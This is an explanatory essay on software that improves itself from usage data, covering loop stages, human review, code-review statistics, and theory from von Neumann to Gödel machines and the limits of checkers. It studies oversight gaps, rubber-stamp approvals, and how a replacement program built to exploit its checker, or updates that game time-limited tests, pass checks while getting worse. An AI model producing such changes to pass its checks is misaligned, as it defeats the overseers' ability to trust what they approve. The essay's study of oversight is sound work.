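# Recursive Self-Building Software: Can Systems That Learn from Their Own Use Build New Systems Without People?

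## What self-building software is and how it works

Self-building software changes its own design or makes new software based on what it observes. Most of what it observes is usage data, which records how people use a program and how the program performs, such as clicks, errors, response times and ratings. Companies have long collected this data, and their employees have studied it and written the next version. Self-building software automates some or all of that work. The idea goes back at least to the 1960s, but for decades nobody had a good way to automate the writing of new code. Language models, the AI systems that produce text and code, now do that routinely. This makes it possible to test the old speculation that such software could come to design new systems with no person involved.

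### The improvement loop

Self-building software works in a cycle called the improvement loop, which has six stages: observing, diagnosing, proposing, building, checking and releasing. In an invented example, a small hotel takes bookings through a form on its website, and many visitors abandon it at the same step.

The software observes that of every 1,000 people who start the form, 380 leave on the page for contact details, and hardly anyone leaves elsewhere. It then uses the error log to diagnose the cause. Most of the people who left had just seen the message "invalid phone number", and most were connecting from abroad. The form rejects any number that begins with a plus sign. The software proposes two changes, accepting international numbers or making the phone number optional, and writes the code to build both versions. It first checks them with the hotel's existing tests, such as whether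 a booking still reaches the database and whether the card payment still goes through. Each version then goes to a tenth of visitors for two weeks. The software releases the version with more completed bookings to everyone and uses its records to start the next round.

Now suppose the version with the optional phone number wins. The hotel gains bookings but can't ring a guest who left no number and hasn't arrived by midnight, and the comparison doesn't measure that loss. A system's objective is the measured quantity it tries to raise or lower, here completed bookings. Its checker is whatever decides that a change is acceptable, here the tests plus the two-week comparison. *The Six Levels of Adaptive Software* (Budd, 2026) describes a similar case, in which one version of a subscription checkout raises sales but also refunds and calls to support. In Budd's account, a sensible system would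 reject it for a version that sells slightly less. The system can make that choice only if somebody has specified that refunds count.

Either a person or a program can carry out any of the six stages. Budd arranges the possibilities as a ladder. At the bottom, people do everything, even if they have analytics dashboards. Higher up, the software flags the phone-number problem and people decide what to do. Above that, it repairs narrow faults or rolls back to the last working version. Higher still, it generates variants, tests them and releases the ones that perform best. The ladder is mostly a forecast, though Budd reports already seeing products on the upper rungs, without naming any.

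Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, write one round of the loop in symbols, which in slightly simplified form are:

$$D_t \sim Q_{U_t}(\cdot \mid S_t, X_t), \qquad \Delta_t \sim \text{Select}_{J_t}(D_t), \qquad S_{t+1} = F(S_t, \Delta_t)$$

Here $S_t$ is the system at round $t$ and $X_t$ is its experience, such as the hotel's usage data. An updater $U_t$ turns these into a set of candidate changes $D_t$. An evaluator $J_t$ (the checker) guides the choice of one change, $\Delta_t$, and $F$ installs it. The notation does not guarantee that $S_{t+1}$ is better than $S_t$.

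### Agents, scaffolds and checkers

In current systems, an agent usually does the diagnosing and the building. An agent is a language model that takes a series of actions, such as editing files and running programs, to reach a goal. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model alone cannot do this because it answers one prompt and stops. The ordinary code, prompts and tools around the model make up the scaffold, which passes the error log to the model, runs the model's commands, returns the results and ends the run. Many engineers call the scaffold the harness. Hugging Face distinguishes the two terms, but the distinction matters mostly in model training.

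A scaffold is readable text and code, so an agent that can edit the hotel's form can also edit its own scaffold if it has access. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes this as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself.

The agent's finished work normally arrives as a pull request, a proposed change that needs a checker's approval before it joins the program's main code. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides checkers into code, models and people. Tests written in code are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they can reject a good answer that their author did not foresee. A second language model can judge open-ended work, though its results vary from run to run and somebody has to calibrate them against human judgement. Human experts set the standard for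 the other two, but they are slow and expensive.

Any of these can fail good work or pass bad work. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Conversely, *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a passing test covers only the behaviour somebody chose to test. Chen and colleagues include this dependence on an evaluator in their definition of self-improvement, in which a system takes part in producing a better version of itself or its outputs, and some evaluator defines "better".

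### Five things a system can change

"The software changed itself" can describe very different events. In the hotel's case the change could fall on any of these:

- A setting, such as how many minutes pass before the form times out. The programmers put the dial there and chose its range.
- A choice among ready-made parts. If programmers have written three phone-number fields, software can try each and keep the best. Self-designing web servers work in this way. The combinations can be new, but the parts are not.
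- Its source code. The agent writes a phone-number field that nobody had written before.
- The procedure that makes the changes: the agent's instructions for reading error logs, say, or the rule by which a variant wins.
- A separate new system. The logs show that many visitors are trying to book for groups, and the agent builds a group-booking program beside the old form.

Self-adaptive software has traditionally stayed at the top of this list. It can alter its behaviour while running, but *Self-Evolving Software Agents* (2026) notes that its goals, requirements and capabilities typically remain the ones its designers chose. Access to source code removes much of that limit. *MOSS* (2026), a paper on agents that rewrite their own source, argues that programming languages are Turing-complete, meaning that they can express any computation. Editing code can therefore produce every arrangement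 that editing prompts, stored skills or workflows can, and others besides. The larger set of possible programs also includes many more bad ones, and being able to reach more programs does not help a checker tell the good from the bad.

*Software Self-Extension with SelfEvolve* (2026) describes a design for software that writes new features for itself while it runs, from a user's plain request. Ordinary programming tools write code for a developer to integrate later, whereas this design removes the developer from the process.

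Zhou and colleagues distinguish repairing the form from changing the agent that repairs it. The two are easy to confuse because both may consist of edits to code. Fixing the phone-number field improves the hotel's website but does not change the agent.

### Where "recursive" begins

Recursive self-improvement means lasting changes that also make a system better at producing its next changes. Retrying doesn't qualify. If the agent's first repair fails a test, it may read the failure message, edit the code again and pass, but it starts the next job from the same place as before. Schmid remarks in *Recursive Self-Improvement* that retrying is easy to mistake for learning. Gong and colleagues call it local improvement. They use "persistent adaptation" for cases where the agent stores a note, such as to check number formats whenever foreign visitors leave a form, and uses it later. They reserve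 "recursive development" for changes to the procedures that generate, judge or admit later changes. In the symbols above, this requires $U$ or $J$ to change as well as $S$.

Changing the procedure is still no proof of having improved it. Suppose the agent rewrites its method for reading logs, and afterwards needs three proposals to find a successful repair where it used to need ten. That would be evidence of recursion; a rise in completed bookings would not. Zhou and colleagues give a general form for such a comparison. Run the updated agent $A_{t+1}$ and the old agent $A_t$ on tasks $q$ that played no part in the update, with the same computing budget $B$, and average the difference in score:

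$$\Delta J_t = \mathbb{E}_q\left[s(A_{t+1}, q; B) - s(A_t, q; B)\right]$$

A positive value means the agent is better. It would show recursion only if the tasks themselves consisted of finding improvements, and few coding tests have tasks like that.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (July 2026) revives a 2015 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that draws the same distinction. A virus that scrambles its own code to escape detection modifies itself but gains no ability. A system that optimises within a fixed method is weakly recursive and meets diminishing returns. Strong recursion requires the method of improvement itself to improve, and the paper finds no deployed system that has convincingly achieved it.

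Schmid's definition is close to the one above, but he also requires a system to make its own tests harder without becoming able to cheat on them. Chen and colleagues likewise reserve "open-ended" recursion for systems that change the criteria of improvement as well as themselves. Requiring the tests to change seems stricter than necessary, because an agent that gets steadily faster at finding good changes is improving its ability to improve, even if people wrote and locked its tests.

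Recursion requires that the gains of one cycle help the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that this can happen across a system of agents, people, automatic tests and computers, not only in a single program that rewrites itself. The term "recursive" therefore does not specify how much of the work people do, and the paper recommends that anyone using the term state this.

### In, on or out of the loop

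The usual terms for how much people are involved come from the debate over autonomous weapons. In Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a robot with a human in the loop uses force only on a human command, one with a human on the loop acts under an operator who can override it, and one with the human out of the loop needs no human input. *What role for humans in the AI SDLC* (Hudson, 2026) applies these terms to the software development life cycle (SDLC). In the loop, a person approves or edits each change before it goes in, so the hotel's manager might read every pull request. On the loop, the AI runs mostly unattended while people watch and intervene on exceptions, so the manager might get a daily list of releases with a button to undo them. Out of the loop, no step requires a person, and the manager might see only the bookings come in.

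Writers use "in the loop" and "on the loop" inconsistently. Chen and colleagues describe people who audit results and control what gets deployed as on the loop. Hudson would describe a person who approves each deployment as in the loop. Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, uses "on the loop" for a person who responds to disappointing output by changing the scaffold that produced it rather than the output itself. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that people were "on the loop" unless they also know what those people could see and stop.

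It may also be untrue in practice. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision was so limited that the supervisor was effectively out of the loop, and a hotel manager who never opens the daily list is in the same position. However, people who are absent from every round can still have set the system's limits. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) requires a self-evolving agent to decide when and what to change without approval of each step, but allows its designers to set safety limits and restrict the search.

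### From evolving machines to coding agents

In 1967 Brodey and Lindgren, in *Human Enhancement Through Evolutionary Technology*, asked engineers to build machines that would evolve along with their users. They complained that existing machines forced everyone to behave like an average person. Their model was a good tennis teacher, who watches and corrects pupils and pushes them a little past what they can already do. A machine might track its user in a similar way, even by heart rate and eye movements, and the machine and user would change each other. They admitted that the artificial intelligence this needed did not yet exist.

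The next version was more modest and much closer to working engineering. IBM worried that computer systems were becoming too complicated for people to run. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003) proposed attaching to each component a manager program that would monitor it, analyse the readings, plan a response and carry it out. Administrators would set only high-level goals. A system might monitor its own use, install an upgrade, test the result and go back to the old version if the tests failed.

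Unlike the six stages above, the cycle of monitor, analyse, plan and execute does not include building. In the paper's example, an upgrade to an accounting system brings in five new modules, and tests find faulty output in three. The system reverts the upgrade, uses the logs to identify the module responsible, and sends a report to a human developer, who fixes the code. Kephart and Chess expected people to hand over the rest of the work gradually, first letting such systems collect information, then advise, then act on lower-level decisions.

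In *Conscientious Software* (2006), Gabriel and Goldman of Sun Microsystems Laboratories went further. They wanted software to take responsibility for its own future, and they expected redesign to move from the developer's office to the place where the software is used. A program would carry its own source code and tests, run the tests constantly, and detect where people struggled, for instance from a run of "undo" commands in one spot. They proposed separating the code that does the program's job from the code that keeps the program running. At first, though, what the software learned would go back to its developers, and self-adaptation would come "later or someday".

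Coding agents filled the gap. At Anthropic, according to its *When AI builds itself*, chatbots wrote short pieces of code for people to copy across from 2023 to 2025, agents wrote and edited whole files from 2025, and by 2026 agents were running code and handing hours of work to other agents. *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* (Kumari, 2026) describes the same shift among programmers at large, from tools that complete a line to agents that change several files, run the tests and submit the result for review. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026) gives figures from *Octoverse* (2026), the annual report of GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Agents started 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and over 40% in September, some 110 million in that month. Projects merged 90% of the pull requests with agent involvement within two weeks, against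 about 86% of the others.

Those figures show that a great deal of machine-written code gets accepted, but not that the software is building itself. An agent can open a pull request because a developer told it to, without any usage data, and the code may be merged after a careful reading or none at all. What people supplied and what the checker was are better ways to distinguish the cases than the share of machine-written code. For the hotel, people supplied the objective, the tests and the rule that the version with more bookings wins. The checker was those tests and a count of bookings, and it approved a form that left the hotel unable to telephone its guests.

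## The argument that people could drop out of system construction

In the hotel's case, the winning form went live without anyone's signature. The argument that people could drop out of building software altogether extends that pattern. It has five premises:

1. Use reveals what should change in a program.
2. Software can turn what use reveals into working code.
3. More and more users are themselves software, so machines observe machines.
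4. Each human approval slows the loop and costs money.
5. Competition therefore removes the approvals.

If all five hold, agents find the faults, write the repairs and release them. An agent that can write a repair can also write a new program, so the same loop would eventually produce new systems without people.

In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop of people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) give a version of the competition premise. They expect competitive pressure to make AI developers automate their own research as fast as they can, even if the developers dislike the effects. People would then have less time to review outputs that researchers already find hard to understand. The workshop was about AI research, but a company that sells booking software faces a milder form of the same pressure.

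### The LightCMS case

LightCMS is a program for running a website. Its owner built it with the coding agent Claude Code for other agents to operate. Metavert's *Software, Heal Thyself* (2026) is the owner's account of what happened in March 2026. An agent called Claude Cowork had been updating the site on request. When asked what would make the work easier, it made eight requests, ordered by how much trouble each problem caused. The first was to fix a bug that sometimes reset the site's visual theme to blank after an edit, which the agent then had to restore. The agent estimated that this bug accounted for 30–40% of its redundant commands.

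The owner passed the list to Claude Code, which had access to the source code and made all eight changes in one session. Agents now had 54 commands instead of 41, and a job that had taken three commands took one. Cowork then built a temporary page, ran tests on it, deleted it and reported that the bug was gone.

The owner had also asked Claude Code for suggestions. Its list overlapped with Cowork's but left out the theme bug. Claude Code had written the program but had never run it in real use. This is decent evidence that use reveals faults that inspection misses, and that the user can be a machine.

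Metavert concludes that the software "literally improved itself". The same account shows how much the owner decided:

- to build a website tool for agents, and to give one agent the run of the site and another the source code
- which updates the site needed, which produced the experience that Cowork drew on
- that the work looked clumsy enough to ask about
- what to ask, which confined the answer to the tool's interfaces for agents
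- whether the list of requests was sensible, and what took priority
- how to word the list as a prompt, and which agent should get it
- when to deploy the new version
- that Cowork should verify it
- that Cowork's test report was good enough.

Only a few of these are approvals. Most of the others start a piece of work, and the argument doesn't account for them, because cost and competition give a company a reason to remove approvals but don't start the work. Without the approvals, the LightCMS loop would still need someone to start it. Software could do some of this. A timer could put the question to Cowork every Friday, and a script could forward the answer. Metavert expects the handoffs to become automatic in roughly this way, with people left to set strategic direction. That seems plausible, but a person would still have decided what the website was for.

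### What usage records leave out

Usage records show what people do, which is not always what they want. Suppose the hotel's software has a function that moves every guest due that night to another hotel. Staff have used it once in six years, when a pipe burst. A program that looks for useless features would put this one near the top of its list. Deleting it would make the software smaller and cheaper to maintain, and every number the system tracks would improve until another pipe burst and staff needed the function.

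The records also come only from people who use the program as it stands. They can show that foreign visitors have trouble with the phone number, but not much about the wedding planner who never visited because the hotel had no way to book twenty rooms. This matters little for repairs but a good deal for the claim that the loop would design new systems.

A defender of the argument can answer that software can ask for feedback, as the LightCMS owner did, instead of relying on clicks, and that an agent will explain its difficulties at length every time it is asked. A programmer can also protect the emergency function with a test that fails if the function disappears. Both answers are good, but the test works only for emergencies somebody thought of, and a person has to write that knowledge into it beforehand.

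Another difficulty is that machine users may ask for changes that don't help the people being served. Cowork's requests were mostly about doing its own job in fewer steps and with less risk. The owner wanted a good website, and its readers presumably wanted something good to read, but Metavert's account includes no measure of whether they got it. With several layers of agents between a program and the people it serves, each layer could become more efficient without improving the service. Customers would eventually notice and leave, but that feedback is slow and still comes from people.

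The strongest evidence on turning findings into code comes from narrow jobs. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that lands about 3,000 changes a week in the company's code, 59% of them without human revisions. The agent removes dead code, fixes broken tests and moves programs to newer frameworks. For each kind of job, it follows a "runbook", a prepared prompt with instructions and limits.

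### Why approvals become expensive

Suppose a change takes nine hours to build and one hour to approve. Dropping the approval would save a tenth of the time, hardly worth the risk. Now let agents build twenty times faster. Building takes 27 minutes, the approval still takes an hour, and dropping it would make the whole process more than three times as fast. If building takes $b$ hours, approval takes $a$ hours and agents speed up building by a factor of $s$, then dropping the approval multiplies the speed of the loop by

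$$\frac{b/s + a}{b/s} = 1 + \frac{a s}{b}$$

The temptation therefore grows in step with the agents' speed, even if reviewers work exactly as they always did.

Toner and colleagues describe the same arithmetic, known in computing as Amdahl's law, as a reason to expect people to stay. The work that nobody can automate limits the speed of the whole process, so progress remains manageable and people remain closely involved. They also describe an "expanding pie", in which researchers keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. Both arguments assume that machines can't do the work left to people. But when the remaining step is an approval, a company can drop the requirement whether or not a machine could do the reviewer's job.

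Human reviewers are under pressure. Adams and colleagues report that developers at Meta submitted 51% more changes per month than a year earlier, with AI agents behind more than 80% of the increase, and that the average change a person landed had about twice as many lines. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Each machine-written change may also take more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Anthropic also reports that human review is becoming a bottleneck.

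### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines terms for this problem. The paper is about AI research, but the terms fit any software. Oversight means understanding a process and exercising informed control over it. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs, and oversight capacity is how much people and their tools could provide. The oversight gap is the difference between demand and the oversight the process actually gets. A company with plenty of qualified reviewers can still have a gap if it skips reviews to save money or through negligence.

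Take an invented company whose agents propose 400 changes a day and whose staff can read 100. If nothing merges without a reader, 300 more changes join the queue every day. After a month of 20 working days the backlog is 6,000, which would take the staff 60 days to clear if the agents stopped. If the company merges everything instead, 75% goes in unread. When the agents reach 800 a day, the unread share rises to 87.5%. With $N$ changes and capacity to read $C$ of them, the share is

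$$1 - \frac{C}{N}$$

Hiring enough people to read 200 a day would bring it back to 75%, until the agents doubled their output again.

The oversight gap consists of the changes that need a person's judgement but don't get it, so it can differ from the unread share. If only 80 of the 400 changes need judgement and people read those 80 properly, there is no gap, even though 320 go unread. If all 400 need it and the staff approve their 100 without looking, the log shows 100 approvals but the gap covers all 400.

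Automation can widen or narrow the gap. Chan and colleagues note that agents leave fuller logs than people do, tolerate constant monitoring, may come to make fewer errors, and free up staff time for checking. But agents also produce more work to check. A company may cut staff because of them, and the remaining staff may lose the hands-on knowledge they need to spot mistakes. The time saved could just as easily go into producing more as into checking.

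### Whether competition removes approvals

People with authority over a project can remove the approvals it requires, and some organisations have done so while others have kept them. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes how an AI team works at StrongDM, which builds security infrastructure. One of the team's rules is "Code must not be reviewed by humans". People write specifications and scenarios, and agents write and run code until it meets those specifications and scenarios. Willison (2026), a programmer who had seen a demonstration, connects this with the "Dark Factory", a name for development in which nobody looks at the agents' code. People at StrongDM still specify what the software is meant to do and correct the system as a whole. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the practice inverts the way we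 assign responsibility for what software does, and that regulation isn't ready for it.

LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, took the opposite course. It lets contributors use any AI tool they like, but they must read everything the tool writes before asking anyone else to review it, and they answer for the result. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* attributes the rule to a rise during 2025 in nuisance contributions that wasted reviewers' time. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* similarly makes the human submitter responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code, and it forbids agents to add the sign-off line that certifies a contribution. According to the argument, a shortage of reviewers' time will lead projects to remove approvals, but it led LLVM to require an extra reading by the contributor.

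Companies may be less able to work slowly than open-source projects such as LLVM and Linux, but they also lose money when they release faults, and some customers will pay for caution. Amazon's experience is too disputed to show whether companies favor speed or caution. Press reports in March 2026 linked outages on its shopping site to AI tools and said the company was tightening approvals in response. Amazon denies that AI-written code caused any of the outages and that it introduced new approval requirements. Fortune (2026) relays the Financial Times's finding that an internal document had at first named AI-assisted changes as a factor.

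Public GitHub records don't show human approval disappearing. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that over half of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards the rate for human pull requests, about 14%. Some projects are stricter with agents than with people. In the five repositories that *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared, 12% of agent pull requests without a third party's approval were merged, compared with 61% of human ones. In most of the human cases, the author merged their own pull request.

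Human approval can become a formality, though. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code during the first seven months of 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from their first tenth of reviews to their last. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. Yu and colleagues suspect that habit is the cause, but they had no measure of the code's quality. If the agents improved, approving more of their work was reasonable.

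Agarwal and colleagues treat their result as the opposite of this one, but both can be true. Yu's data end at about the time the fall in unreviewed merges begins, and whether anyone reviewed a pull request is a separate question from how carefully they did so. Pull request records are a poor measure of care. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged agent pull requests and found that 79.1% had no visible exchange with a reviewer and no reviewer edits, but somebody may have read each of those carefully and had nothing to add.

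The counts also depend on who qualifies as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that for 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who looked at the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Agents also already do much of the reviewing, whether or not they do it reliably. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that among agent pull requests with a recorded review, 57.63% had reviews only from agents and 8.08% only from people.

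### Reading only the risky changes

A company can also reserve human review for the changes most likely to do harm. Meta does this with a system called RADAR. For an agent's change, fixed rules first exclude sensitive code. A model trained to predict production incidents then ranks the change by risk, and a language model reads the code. Changes that pass every stage merge after a delay, during which a person can still reject them. The rest go to human reviewers.

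By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes, including human-written ones, and landed over 331,000. Developers later reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. But Meta had picked these changes for their low risk, so they would probably have caused few incidents under human review as well. Adams and colleagues don't present the comparison as causal.

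In the invented company, a screen that clears 75% of the 400 changes leaves 100, which is all the staff can read. At 800 changes, it would have to clear 87.5%. These percentages are the same as before because screening doesn't increase how much people can read. It only chooses what they read, but a good choice can put many more harmful changes in front of them. To explain how they tune their risk model, Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. If 5 of the 400 changes were harmful, staff who read the 40 flagged changes would see 3 of them, while 40 changes chosen at random would include an average of one harmful change every other day. The 2 harmful changes that weren't flagged would get only the automatic checks.

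The boundary can also move. Meta relaxed one of its risk limits from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues saw no sign of harm. That is a sensible reason to relax a limit, but if each good record justifies the next step, human review could shrink to almost nothing without anyone deciding to abolish it. For now, people set the limits at Meta, and a runbook that has caused an incident in the past 60 days can't skip human review.

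### Three claims that need different evidence

The claim that software can build systems without people may mean that this is possible, that it is already happening, or that it can be done safely. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

Showing that people could drop out of system construction requires running the whole loop without human help. The LightCMS case doesn't show this because the owner stepped in at every handoff, although most of the handoffs look easy to automate. Chan and colleagues treat ability tests as early signs of automation, but warn that benchmarks lack the vague goals and messy feedback of real work.

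Whether people are dropping out of system construction is a question about what companies do in practice. Chan and colleagues propose tracking which actions a company lets its AI systems take without approval and how its staff spend their hours. They caution that written permissions can mislead, since exceptions may be easy to get and approvals may be a formality. StrongDM's rules are evidence that a company will build software from code nobody has read, but not that it will build software nobody has specified.

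Measuring safety requires counting failures according to how closely people reviewed the work. Chan and colleagues propose that companies record, for samples of AI-generated work, whether a person reviewed it, which defects turned up, when, and how serious they were. Meta's incident figures come close to this but lack a fair comparison. Meta could get one by having people also review a random sample of the changes that RADAR clears, then comparing incidents in that sample with incidents among the other cleared changes. Incidents are rare, so the sample would have to be large, but RADAR has handled as many as 25,000 changes in a day.

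## What theory says about a system that designs its successor

Mathematicians asked whether a machine could design a better machine long before anyone could write self-building software. Some of their results show that a machine can construct its own successor, and others show that there are limits to what it can verify about that successor. None of these results predicts how much better the successor would be than the original.

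### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

In *The general and logical theory of automata*, a 1948 lecture, the mathematician John von Neumann outlined a machine that could make something at least as complicated as itself. Examples such as a car factory, which is more complicated than a car, suggest that machines can only make things simpler than themselves.

*From Idea to Reality*, a history of such machines, explains the design. A builder, $A$, reads a tape and constructs whatever machine it describes. A copier, $B$, duplicates the tape without interpreting it. A control unit, $C$, coordinates the two so that the new machine gets its own copy of the tape. If the tape describes all three parts, the machine reproduces itself completely.

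The machine has to use the tape twice, once as instructions and once as something to copy. Otherwise the tape would need to contain a description of itself, which would need to contain a description of that description, and so on forever. Von Neumann's tape describes only the machinery, because the copier duplicates the tape.

Now let the tape also describe an extra device $D$, such as a calculator. Writing $\Phi(X)$ for a tape that describes $X$, one round of reproduction is

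$$(A+B+C) \text{ with } \Phi(A+B+C+D) \;\longrightarrow\; (A+B+C+D) \text{ with } \Phi(A+B+C+D)$$

The child machine has a calculator that its parent lacked, and it can pass the calculator on. Von Neumann held that this requires a minimum level of complexity, below which machines produce only simpler machines. According to the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a machine reaches this threshold when it has a stored description and a constructor that can build anything described to it. A later paper, *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems*, proves that a threshold exists in a formal model, and that in most cases the capacity to produce further generations shrinks irreversibly from parent to descendant.

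The construction does not explain where the description of $D$ comes from. Von Neumann proposed that it evolves through random changes to the tape, which offspring inherit. A person could also write the description. Either way, the machine builds better offspring only after something else has supplied the description. Von Neumann also left out fuel and repairs, and his one detailed design was so large (about 200,000 cells on a simulated grid) that no working version appeared for another forty years.

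Software has it easier, since copying code costs almost nothing. A program can also work with its own code even if nobody hands it a copy. This follows from a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, state as follows. For any procedure $f$ that turns one program's code into another's, there is a program $e$ such that

$$\varphi_e = \varphi_{f(e)}$$

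where $\varphi_e$ is whatever program $e$ computes. Let $f$ take a piece of code and write a program that counts the characters in it. The theorem guarantees a program $e$ that behaves exactly like $f(e)$, so $e$ counts the characters in its own code.

An English sentence can do something similar, as in *Write the following words, then write them again in quotation marks: "Write the following words, then write them again in quotation marks:"* Anyone who follows this instruction will produce the same line, because the phrase appears once as an instruction and once as text to copy, like von Neumann's tape. A coding agent doesn't need this method, since it can open the file that holds its scaffold. But the theorem matters for the limits on checkers, because a program that can refer to its own code can also predict a checker's verdict on that code.

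### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a way for a machine to choose its own next design. The machine rewrites itself only when it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. It works like this:

1. The starting software contains a problem solver, which acts in the world and may be quite poor, and a proof searcher, which runs alongside it. It also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the starting software itself, the possible behaviour of the environment, and the objective, such as expected total reward over the machine's remaining life.
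2. The searcher runs many short programs that write proofs. Each program can propose a rewrite of the machine's code. It can extend a proof only with an axiom, a valid inference or a recorded observation of the machine's own state, so no false step gets in.
3. The searcher looks for a proof that switching to the rewrite at a time $t_1$, slightly in the future, beats carrying on:

$$u(\text{switch at } t_1) > u(\text{keep searching at } t_1)$$

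4. When it finds one, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem shows that any rewrite the machine adopts is better than waiting for another. Before adopting a rewrite, the machine must prove that doing so is worth more than continuing to search, and the value of continuing to search includes every rewrite it might find later. If waiting for one of those were worth more, the claim would be false, and consistent axioms would not yield a proof of it. The same reasoning covers later rewrites, since the proof has to take into account what the new software will go on to do to itself.

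Schmidhuber calls this global optimality, but the rewrite is optimal only relative to the axioms, objective and searcher that people put in at the start. The theorem holds even if the searcher never finds a proof, in which case the machine never changes.

One reason nobody runs a company's software this way is that the search takes too long. Schmidhuber's searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. A program of 20 instructions, in a language that has 10 to choose from, gets 1 part in $10^{20}$ of the time. If it needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the search may take around $10^{23}$ steps, or some three million years at a billion steps a second. The design works with any initial searcher, so a better theorem prover would greatly shorten the search.

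A better prover would still need someone to supply the axioms. To prove that the hotel should make the phone number optional, the machine would need formal assumptions about how guests respond to forms and how much an unreachable guest costs the hotel. Schmidhuber answers that axioms can express uncertainty as probabilities. They can, but somebody still has to state the range of possibilities. If the assumptions were wrong, the machine would install the wrong form even though its proof was valid. Schmidhuber also leaves open which theorems to build in so that a practical machine needn't prove them from scratch. The later Darwin Gödel Machine avoids the problem by testing its rewrites instead of proving that they help.

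### Why no checker works for every program

Under Rice's theorem, from 1953, no program can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary program has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do. This limit applies to deciding whether a new version behaves better than the old one.

Moser and colleagues show that any automatic checker that always stops and gives a verdict will misjudge at least one replacement program. Suppose the old program outputs 0 where the right answer is 1, and the checker reads both the old program and a proposed replacement. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a replacement that runs the checker on the old program and its own code, then outputs 0 if the checker accepts it and 1 if the checker rejects it. The checker therefore either approves a program that is no better than the old one or rejects a real improvement.

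The same limit applies to a checker that uses random numbers, provided it has to be right at least two thirds of the time on every case. Keeping the checker's code secret makes the replacement it fails on harder to find but doesn't eliminate it. Asking the checker to pick just one improvement from a list of proposals, instead of judging each one, doesn't help either.

But these limits apply to a checker that has to work for every possible program. A programmer can still prove that a particular sorting routine sorts correctly, and Rice's theorem doesn't prevent a machine from doing the same. Schmidhuber remarks that the theorem's infinite domains hardly matter to a machine that will encounter only a limited number of events. The perverse replacement is also unlikely to arise by accident, but an agent that has learned what its tests check could produce something close to it.

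Time limits restore the guarantee, at a price. If the checker runs each of a fixed number of candidates for a fixed number of steps, it can find any candidate that scores better within those steps. The perverse replacement fails, because it would have to run the whole checker inside its own time limit. The price is that the checker now guarantees the measured score and nothing else. Moser and colleagues give a construction that, for ten tasks, runs as follows:

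| Round | Solved within the time limit | Solved eventually | Score the checker sees | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes one task fast and breaks another that the program used to solve slowly. All five updates meet the checker's standard, so it correctly approves them, but the program loses half its ability. This kind of loss involves no trickery or self-reference, and I expect it to be far more common than the perverse replacement.

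 Longer tests from time to time would expose it.

A checker can also accept only changes that come with a proof of improvement. It will then never approve a bad change, but it will reject infinitely many good ones. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) derives a similar trade-off statistically for cases where good and bad changes look partly alike. If the probabilities of approving a bad change must add up to a finite total over infinitely many rounds, so must the probabilities of approving a good one. A company that makes a few thousand changes and can tolerate a few faults doesn't face that constraint.

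Moser and colleagues exclude human checkers from their theorems because a person is not a program that always halts with a verdict. This exclusion is not evidence that people judge changes better than such programs do, since it also applies to a reviewer who approves changes without reading them.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent acts only after proving the action safe, and wants to hand over to a faster successor that works the same way. The agent can't check all of the successor's actions in advance, so it has to prove in general that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. If both use the same logic, the agent must prove its own logic reliable.

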